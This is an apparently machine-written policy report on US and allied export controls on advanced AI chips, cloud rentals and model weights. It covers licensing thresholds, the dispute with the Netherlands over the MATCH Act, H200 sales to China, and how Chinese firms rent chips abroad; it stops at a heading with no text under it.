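# Extending allied export controls on AI chips to cloud computing and model weights

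## Background: chips, rented computing, model weights and nonproliferation

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government license before sending specified goods, software or technology to specified places or people, or for specified uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some of its allies restrict exports of the machines that make those chips. The American rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles exports with both civilian and military uses.

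A company can use AI chips without buying them by renting computing power in someone else's data center, so the chips never move. It can also obtain a model that another company has already trained, which is a file. Governments that control chip exports therefore have to decide whether to control rentals and model files as well, using laws that developed around physical goods.

### Chips, computing time and weights

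Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and specialized chips such as Nvidia's H100 perform many of these operations at once. Engineers measure the total in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 1.7 × 10^20 operations on 8-bit numbers per day, though it performs fewer in real training runs. The same kinds of chip also run the finished model each time someone uses it.

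Developers do not need to own this hardware. Cloud providers buy and install the chips and sell time on them. Customers log in from wherever they are, upload code and data, and download the results. Using chips in someone else's data center over a network, without receiving them, is called remote access.

Training produces a model's weights, the numerical parameters the model has learned. Anyone who holds the weights can run and modify the model without asking the developer. Training may occupy thousands of chips for months, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them and sell only the use of the model (closed-weight models). Even then, a competitor can train its own model on the answers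 it buys to reproduce some of the original's abilities, a practice known as distillation.

Anyone with a copied model still needs chips to run it. Answering one user's questions takes a small fraction of the hardware that training took, but serving millions of people or running thousands of copies in parallel takes a lot. Chip controls therefore still limit how much a rival can do with stolen weights, but they are much less effective against a group that wants to run one copy for one purpose.

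### An item, a service and a piece of information

Export law treats chips, rented computing and model weights differently. The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and the codes on the Commerce Control List, the American list of controlled items, reflect this division. Advanced chips are listed under 3A090, where the A stands for equipment. BIS briefly listed the weights of certain closed-weight models under 4E091, where the E stands for technology.

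Renting out computing power does not fit easily into any of the categories. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's earlier advice that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS reasoned that the provider ships and transmits nothing to the user. WilmerHale considers the remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 a significant exception to that advice, and says BIS appears to be claiming wider authority under its governing statute.

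A government can control a chip's export with a single decision at the border. A rental goes on for months and the customer can change, so the control has to continue as long as the service does. But the provider can also switch a customer off, which nobody can do to a chip already in Shanghai. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the move to remote access as a shift from blocking separate shipments to managing the accumulation and use of computing power over time. If a model's weights leak even once, the control on that model has failed permanently, because access to them can't be reviewed later or cut off.

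Two other rules about information come up in government discussions of model weights. Technology and software that are already public generally fall outside the EAR, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* explains, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to produce firearms. Information can also count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, called a deemed export.

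### What nonproliferation means, and what officials fear

Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading by denying others the inputs to it. For AI, those inputs are computing power and trained model weights, which let someone use a model without having to train it.

One reason to control the inputs to AI is that a model's dangerous abilities are not separate from its useful ones. A model that finds software errors for maintainers can find the same errors for an intruder, and one that helps a chemist with a failed synthesis may also help someone make a dangerous substance. When a chip leaves the factory, the model it will train usually does not exist yet and cannot be tested, so regulators use the amount of computing power as a stand-in for the model's abilities.

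Officials have stated their fears in the rules themselves. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology, and that China wants the chips in order to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. The bureau's remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives as examples more effective weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation.

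The worry about cyberattacks is scale as much as skill, because a model that can find and exploit a flaw can try thousands of targets at once if it has enough chips. The worry about biological and chemical weapons is expertise, because a patient and knowledgeable assistant might help a small group solve the practical problems that would otherwise stop it. Military use covers weapons design, intelligence analysis and operational planning, and the feared user is a state with laboratories and a budget. Limits on large quantities of chips mainly constrain armies, which need a great deal of computing power, while a small group might need only one stolen model.

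The passages from BIS give a government's reasons for acting and do not measure what any model can do. They also mix two aims: keeping certain abilities away from anyone dangerous, and staying ahead of China. The chip rules mostly follow the second aim, since whether they apply depends on the country where the chips are going or where the company has its headquarters. The Institute for Security and Technology asks what end state the controls are supposed to bring about and how anyone would measure success, and treats the question as unresolved. The same control can look like a success or a failure depending on the aim. A two-year delay might matter a great deal in a military competition, but rather little when the aim is to contain a capability whose spread can't be reversed.

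### One shipment of servers

Suppose a manufacturer in Texas sells 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data center operator in Norway. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) lists the questions the manufacturer has to answer on a single page. The manufacturer answers most of them itself. An exporter may classify its own goods without asking BIS, but it remains liable if it makes a mistake.

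The United States has jurisdiction because the servers leave from Texas. It would probably also have jurisdiction if they left from a factory in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to foreign-made items produced with US technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that the rule can cover an item that contains no American parts and never passes through the United States. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to every destination. The controls still apply after export, so the Norwegian buyer would have to ask the same questions before sending the servers on.

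**Is the item on the list?** For chips this turns on total processing performance, or TPP, the BIS measure of a chip's computing power. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet figures normally include this doubling, so one only needs to multiply them by the bit length.

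NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 in its larger version, with an asterisk. The footnote to an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains the asterisk: the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, and without it the speed is half as high. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

so the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The 16-bit figures give the same product, because the chip does half as many operations of twice the length.

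The entry covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. It also covers smaller chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of area is high enough, which makes it harder to avoid the control by selling several modest chips instead of one large one. TPP does not measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often determines how useful the chip is. BIS controls the fast memory under a separate paragraph of the entry. Servers that contain listed chips are covered by separate entries, mainly 4A090.

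**Where is it going?** These servers don't need a license for Norway on the basis of destination alone. They do for China and, since November 2026, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. In those five countries, buyers with an American parent can avoid the requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

**Who is the end user?** The manufacturer needs a license to supply a restricted company, wherever that company is located. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS calls the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, and they include China. The manufacturer therefore needs a license to supply the Norwegian operator if a group in Beijing owns it. The manufacturer learns about ownership through a know-your-customer check, an inquiry into who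 the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product.

**What is the end use?** Suppose the operator really is Norwegian but plans to rent all 800 chips to a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The group's aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all its advanced chips, is 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million. The remote access rule applies at 12 million, so a manufacturer that knows of the plan needs a license. It could sell the same servers to the same buyer without one if the tenant were a Norwegian bank. Lawyers call this an end-use control because the requirement depends on the use or the user, not only on the item and destination.

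The regulations contain license exceptions that let an exporter ship without applying for a license. These exceptions seldom apply when an end-use control requires the license. The list entry for powerful chips allows some exceptions for products not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, but the H100 is a data center chip and doesn't qualify for them.

**How does BIS review the application?** The applicant states the aggregate TPP of what it wants to ship, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. A presumption of denial means BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it strong reasons to approve, and a presumption of approval means it approves unless there are strong reasons to refuse. In 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to China and a presumption of approval for most other destinations, provided that no restricted company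 was behind the order. BIS reviews applications under the remote access rule case by case, with neither presumption.

A government can change the review policy it uses to decide license applications without changing the threshold that determines who must apply. The United States did this in January 2026, when it reopened a path to licenses for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more recent chip than the H100.

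BIS can also bypass this sequence by telling a particular company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license for specified transactions. BIS does this without issuing a public rule, so the company's competitors may never learn of the requirement.

### The American chip controls since 2022

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. A year later BIS redrew the thresholds and extended the controls to more countries and to exports anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that this wording did not expressly mention renting, and that Chinese companies barred from buying the best chips appeared free to rent time on them abroad. BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. The Diffusion Rule followed in January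 2025, with worldwide licensing in tiers of countries and the entry for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that, after protests from industry and allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The remote access rule of November 2026 formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the weights entry.

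That last rule refers throughout to "advanced SI semiconductors", meaning advanced AI chips. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies do not have to revise older documents.

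## How allied controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are coordinated

The United States can restrict Nvidia's sales on its own because Nvidia is an American company. Restricting the factories that make AI chips is harder, because some of the machines they use come only from the Netherlands or Japan. Washington has to persuade those governments to adopt similar rules or apply American law directly to their companies, and since 2022 it has done both.

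### Where the leverage comes from

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer by repeatedly laying down a thin film, printing a pattern on it with light, and etching away part of the film. Lithography machines do the printing, and shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns in one exposure. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometers. It also makes the bulk of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometer light and hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

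A fab without an EUV machine can split one fine pattern into several coarser ones and expose the wafer several times. But each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the previous one, and misalignment causes more of the chips to fail.

Other stages are nearly as concentrated. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make most of the advanced tools for coating, etching and inspecting wafers. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's processors and most other leading AI chips. These processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the advanced HBM market, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

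Five governments have jurisdiction over almost everything an advanced fab and its customers need. Their controls on chips take effect sooner than their controls on chipmaking equipment. A ban on chip sales hurts customers as soon as they need more chips, but a fab can use the machines it already has for decades if someone maintains them.

### Agreement inside and outside Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states, is the standing forum for coordinating controls on dual-use goods. Members agree on a common list of items, then each writes the list into its own law and decides license applications itself. They add items by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. Under its founding document, the arrangement is not directed against any state, which makes it an awkward place to organize a policy aimed at China.

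The United States imposed its controls alone in October 2022, then negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies could most easily replace American suppliers. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but have never published its text. That July, Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, without naming China. The Dutch had barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in September 2023 they began to require licenses for its most capable immersion DUV machines. ASML could keep delivering some of these under existing licenses until the end of the year.

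The understanding did not produce a common list. In October 2023 BIS extended its own controls to two older ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when bound for advanced Chinese fabs. It claimed jurisdiction over Dutch machines containing any American parts, although the usual threshold for China is 25% of the value. A year later, the Netherlands added both models to its own rules. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in a pro-Trump newsletter, cites ASML's notice to shareholders that licensing for the two models would pass from the American government to the Dutch one.

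In September 2024, BIS made this kind of exchange a general policy by creating a license exception for exports of certain newly controlled items, including some chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, to countries with equivalent controls. By then, several allies had added similar items to their national lists without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree. The exception gives other governments a reason to copy the American list, because their companies then get easier access to American goods.

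### Reaching foreign companies directly

When a government does not adopt a matching rule, the United States can use the foreign direct product rule instead. Each version of the rule covers foreign-made items based on how they were produced and on where they are going or who will receive them. The first Trump administration used it against Huawei in 2020. TSMC's production lines in Taiwan, which included American machines, had been making chips that Huawei designed in China. Under the new rule, those chips needed an American license, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

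In December 2024 BIS applied the same method to chipmaking equipment. A foreign-made machine of a listed type can fall under the equipment rule if it contains a chip made with American technology, and nearly every modern machine does. BIS exempted exports from about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. It also controlled HBM in the same set of rules. The foreign direct product rule let BIS cover, without a matching Korean law, the memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea.

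The November 2026 rule on remote access also covers fabs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a foreign fab needs a license to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". An authorized designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of favored countries. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

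Companies follow the rule because of what they would lose by ignoring it. ASML, for example, buys light sources and other components from the United States and has many American customers. But the United States cannot revoke a Dutch export license, and it depends on ASML for the fabs it is building at home. Amuse on X describes a case in which American officials used persuasion to stop a sale that the law did not cover. During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer had ordered an EUV machine whose American content was below the legal threshold. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The license lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

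### Gaps between the national rules

Servicing is the largest gap. American companies and citizens have needed a license since October 2022 to support advanced Chinese fabs, which in practice keeps American toolmakers out of them. The Dutch and Japanese rules do not impose the same restriction on ASML's and Tokyo Electron's local engineers, who can keep existing machines running. Spare parts raise a similar problem, since a government may control a complete machine without controlling all its components.

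Allied controls took effect on different dates and covered different equipment, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up on older machines. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times, which also cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Many of these machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, but the same machines can also help make advanced chips through repeated exposures, so the purchases do not show how many AI chips China can make.

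Whether American rules restrict the sale of a tool often depends on which plant will receive it. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, defines an advanced plant as one that makes logic chips below the 16/14-nanometer generation, working memory below 18 nanometers or storage chips with at least 128 layers. An exporter may therefore be able to sell a tool to an older plant but not a newer one, and must then trust the buyer not to move it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors stricter controls, argues that buyers also get around restrictions on named companies by using fronts and reorganizing their businesses.

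American toolmakers complain that foreign rivals pick up the sales they lose. According to Amuse on X, an investigation by John Moolenaar, a Republican committee chairman in the House, found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. These figures include American suppliers' sales, so they are better evidence that the controls left a large market open than that allied companies took it over.

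### A deadline for allies

A bill before Congress would address these complaints. AIP's legislative tracker entry *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the bill reached the House on 2 April with bipartisan support and that the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. The bill would extend the controls to immersion DUV machines for all of China. It would also cover every facility run by five Chinese companies: the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei.

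The bill would give allied governments time to adopt matching controls. If they cannot show progress within 150 days, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself by expanding the foreign direct product rule, according to Senator Ricketts's office (2026). Amuse on X reports that the Senate version allows 150 days plus a single waiver of up to 90 days, while the House version allows 240 days. The House version also forbids officials to use its waiver to accept allied rules that have less practical effect than the American ones.

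By early December the bill had not become law, but it had become much more likely to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Earlier drafts would have banned companies such as ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission.

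The Netherlands objects to the MATCH Act on grounds of sovereignty and because of the cost to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing to Congress, warning that the United States could damage the technological lead it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The European Commission has also asked Congress to drop the bill, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

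Supporters think a legal deadline would make the American threat believable. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that allies have been complacent because they could expect any administration to back down, and that they would negotiate seriously if escalation were automatic. Amuse on X replies that a fixed deadline would also limit what the United States can accept. If the Dutch offered to immediately stop servicing the best machines at several advanced Chinese fabs in return for continued licensing of sales to older ones, a president might reasonably prefer that to a broader ban that takes years to have an effect, but the bill might not let him accept it. The Dutch trade minister has already said that if the bill passes, his government will ask the administration not to enforce it, which suggests that the Dutch do not expect enforcement to be automatic.

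The bill's likely effects are also disputed. Hindustan Times argues that it would reduce the supply of ordinary chips (China makes about two-thirds of those at the 28-nanometer size) and cut the revenue that toolmakers spend on research. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Chinese toolmakers had less than 10% of their home market in 2021 and now have more than 25%, and losing foreign suppliers would give Chinese fabs more reason to buy locally. These are real drawbacks, but the push for domestic tools began well before the bill and would continue without it. The bill could still affect how many more immersion machines China gets in the meantime and how well its existing ones keep working.

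### Trading chips for alignment: the Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried a different form of pressure with its Diffusion Rule, which offered other countries different levels of access to American AI chips. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* outlines three tiers of countries. The rule exempted 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, from the restrictions, capped exports to about 120 other countries, and banned exports to adversaries such as China and Russia.

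For a country in the middle tier, the basic quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 together. At 15,832 TPP for each H100, that came to

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

A government could roughly double its country's chip quota by signing an agreement with the United States to align its export controls and security standards. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count toward the quota. Large cloud companies from the United States and the exempt allies could apply for a general authorization to build data centers abroad, but each could place no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

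Unlike a ban, the design gave governments something to gain by cooperating, but it also publicly ranked friendly countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so Germany could buy chips without a quota and Poland couldn't, although both belong to the single market. The European Commission protested that the whole union should be able to buy American chips without limits. Mondaq reports considerable opposition from allies and from American AI companies, which argued that the rule would weaken their competitiveness. When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it cited harm to diplomacy with the Middle East, South Asia and Europe among its reasons, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

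BIS never enforced the quotas, so nobody knows whether they would have produced much alignment. The rule that formally repealed them in November 2026 went back to licensing by country. Besides the five countries with a high risk of diversion, Holland & Knight lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. A government that wants better treatment now has to negotiate for it without a published formula.

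### What China can make for itself

The equipment controls have limited but not stopped China's production of AI chips. SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines and repeated exposures to make Huawei's Ascend processors. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes SMIC's failure to move beyond the 7-nanometer generation to the American and allied controls. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times estimate that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. At those rates, SMIC has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of usable chips, which takes machine time away from other products.

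Memory is the tighter limit for now. Since the HBM controls of December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have relied increasingly on the grey market for HBM, where they typically pay several times the price outside China, according to The Standard. Huawei raised the indicated price of its most advanced card, the Ascend 950DT, by 20% to 50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Part of the increase is due to a worldwide shortage of HBM rather than the export controls.

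Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The estimate includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations reaches similar numbers while assuming very high production of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

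Huawei also trails Nvidia by a wide margin in sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia's data center business took in nine times as much in a single quarter. Revenue is an inexact measure of computing power because prices differ between the two markets, but only an enormous error could account for a gap that large.

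Nvidia supplies most of the world, so even a few percent of its output is hundreds of thousands of processors. Chinese companies could train a large model by putting enough of them into one project, though they would then have fewer left to serve customers or run other experiments. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow as Chinese HBM production grows through 2030, after which the weaker processors would become the main constraint.

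### The H200 licenses

While Congress was working on stricter equipment controls, the administration allowed China to buy better chips than it could make itself. The H200 has the same peak processing speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set in January 2026. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and exports could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Chinese buyers had to screen for compliance, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, the government could also charge a 25% import tariff.

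Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, defended the sales as a way to strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Nvidia had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Beijing seems to have agreed, because it restricted imports of the H200 to push its technology companies toward domestic processors.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its total data center revenue for that quarter was $107.6 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*), so these sales made up a little over 2%. The $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H200, and Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. The company stopped these shipments in November without giving a reason.

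Reuters, as cited by Financial Express, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An H200 sells for about $25,000 to $30,000, so the quarter's sales of $2.4 billion would amount to between 80,000 and 96,000 chips. Most of the stock in Hong Kong must therefore come from other quarters or other sellers, unless the count is wrong.

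The quantities matter more when set against China's own production. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a report that Huawei is making 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. Huawei has announced a peak of about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for this chip, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. The totals are

Huawei: 750,000 × 8,000 ≈ 6.0 billion TPP

H200s in Hong Kong: 600,000 × 15,832 ≈ 9.5 billion TPP

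If both reports are right, the chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than a year and a half of 950PR production at that rate, even without counting the H200's faster memory. Morrison Foerster notes that US law treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes. Licensed chips there have already left the United States with its approval, and the remaining obstacle is Beijing's import policy, which Beijing can change at any time.

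That weakens the American case for asking the Dutch to give up more sales. Allied equipment controls keep Chinese chip production low over many years, but the United States could offset much of that effect by licensing a single generation of its own chips for sale to China. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress is attaching to the same defense bill, would block sales of the newer Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Eastland does not mention a ban on the H200 in describing the act.

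## How restricted companies rent advanced chips abroad

In the mid-2020s, several of the largest Chinese technology companies rented advanced chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. BIS's published advice suggested that this was legal.

### Why renting fell outside the controls

In a letter to a company that had asked about cloud computing, BIS (2009) advised that renting out computing power falls outside the EAR because nothing is shipped to the user. The provider would be exporting, however, if it gave a foreign customer controlled software or non-public manuals and technical advice. BIS also said that the provider is not the exporter when a customer sends its own results abroad, and that it does not have to ask about customers' nationality.

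The same letter dealt with an early limit on remote access. American companies could ship certain computers abroad without a license if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this limit did not apply to a cloud that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. This reasoning made sense for the customers the company had described, who stored data or ran fixed programs. It is less convincing for a customer that reserves thousands of chips for years, since the operator knows which machines it has set aside.

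BIS later applied its reasoning to software. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that a foreign customer, even a foreign government, does not receive a software export by running a program on an American server without downloading it. This was the bureau's third opinion on cloud services by DeButts's (2014) count, so providers had a fairly settled position to rely on.

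Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could have restricted rentals abroad by attaching conditions to chip export licenses, but BIS did not use this power. The power also applied only to exports that needed a license, and chips bound for Indonesia or Malaysia generally did not need one until November 2026. BIS had fewer tools for data centers inside the United States, because a sale from one American company to another is not an export.

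Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that the gap may have suited Washington. American cloud companies earned money from Chinese customers, intelligence agencies could legally collect information about those customers from the companies, and the government could still threaten to cut off access. Tan inferred these motives; officials did not give them as reasons.

### Uses that already needed a license

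Export law always placed some limits on renting. According to the 2009 letter, an American provider needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider cannot protect itself by avoiding proof. Separate Treasury sanctions could also forbid the service.

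BIS added a warning about AI on 13 May 2025, as the administration was abandoning the Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) named three activities that might require a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them to train AI models for a restricted company
- changing the use or user of chips already abroad so that they train models for a restricted company
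- support or services by an American person that may assist such training

In each case, the license requirement depended on knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a fraud detector for a Chinese bank would not have met that condition. The statement also defined training as feeding data into a model and optimizing it, which left out running a finished model for customers.

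Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* saw more risk in the BIS statement than its narrow wording suggests. By warning cloud providers that Chinese customers might be training military models, BIS made it easier to argue later that a provider had known about the training. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training such models even if they had broken no rule. A cautious provider therefore had a reason to turn away a customer with military links, but not to turn away an ordinary Chinese internet company.

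### How companies arrange the rentals

In an ordinary rental, a foreign operator owns the chips and a Chinese customer pays to use them. Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal of this kind with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

Large customers may want to rent an entire data center, or most of one. The operator then buys the hardware, sometimes with the customer's money, after the customer has committed to renting it. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Renting all or most of a data center is the arrangement most exposed to BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule. According to National Law Review, BIS now says the rule already covered data centers whose main user is a restricted company, so some of their chips may have needed licenses all along. Tom's Hardware's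 *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

A Chinese group can also act through a subsidiary in, for example, Singapore. If the subsidiary buys the chips, the seller needs a license because the ultimate parent is Chinese. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes how this requirement became uncertain after May 2025. The Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some companies wondered whether the requirement had lapsed. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. Officials reportedly disagreed about whether that was true. The uncertainty didn't affect a subsidiary that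 only rented chips, because it never received any.

Other deals depend on an intermediary to bring together the chips, the building and the tenant. The intermediary may be a server maker looking for buyers or a "neocloud", a company that buys AI chips mainly to rent them out.

### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* traced one rental, starting with the sale of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the investigation.

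Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The United States had blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers. But Aivres is an American company and bought the chips in the United States, so the sale was not an export and the restrictions on Inspur did not prevent it.

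Aivres then helped its customer, the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, find a company to rent the chips. Unnamed sources told the *Journal* that Aivres introduced Indosat to INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Representatives of the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, although only INF signed the contract.

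With the contract signed, Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 server racks. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips:

32 × 72 = 2,304 chips

Aivres could supply the racks without a license because Indonesia was not a restricted destination at the time and Indosat is not a Chinese company. Indosat was having them installed in Jakarta in October 2025. INF's staff can then train models from Shanghai on chips that stay in Indonesia.

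Lawyers considered the deal legal. INF, Indosat and Fudan were not on the Entity List, and INF said it did no military research and complied with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive said all foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulatory process, and Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments. Critics objected that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state, whatever the company intends. Since November 2026, a supplier would need a license for this deal, both because the chips are going to Indonesia and because of who will rent them.

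It is less clear how much INF has used the chips. Tan says the company has been training models on them, but cites the *Journal*'s report, which appeared only weeks after the racks were being installed. Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new frontier model.

### Alibaba and Megaspeed

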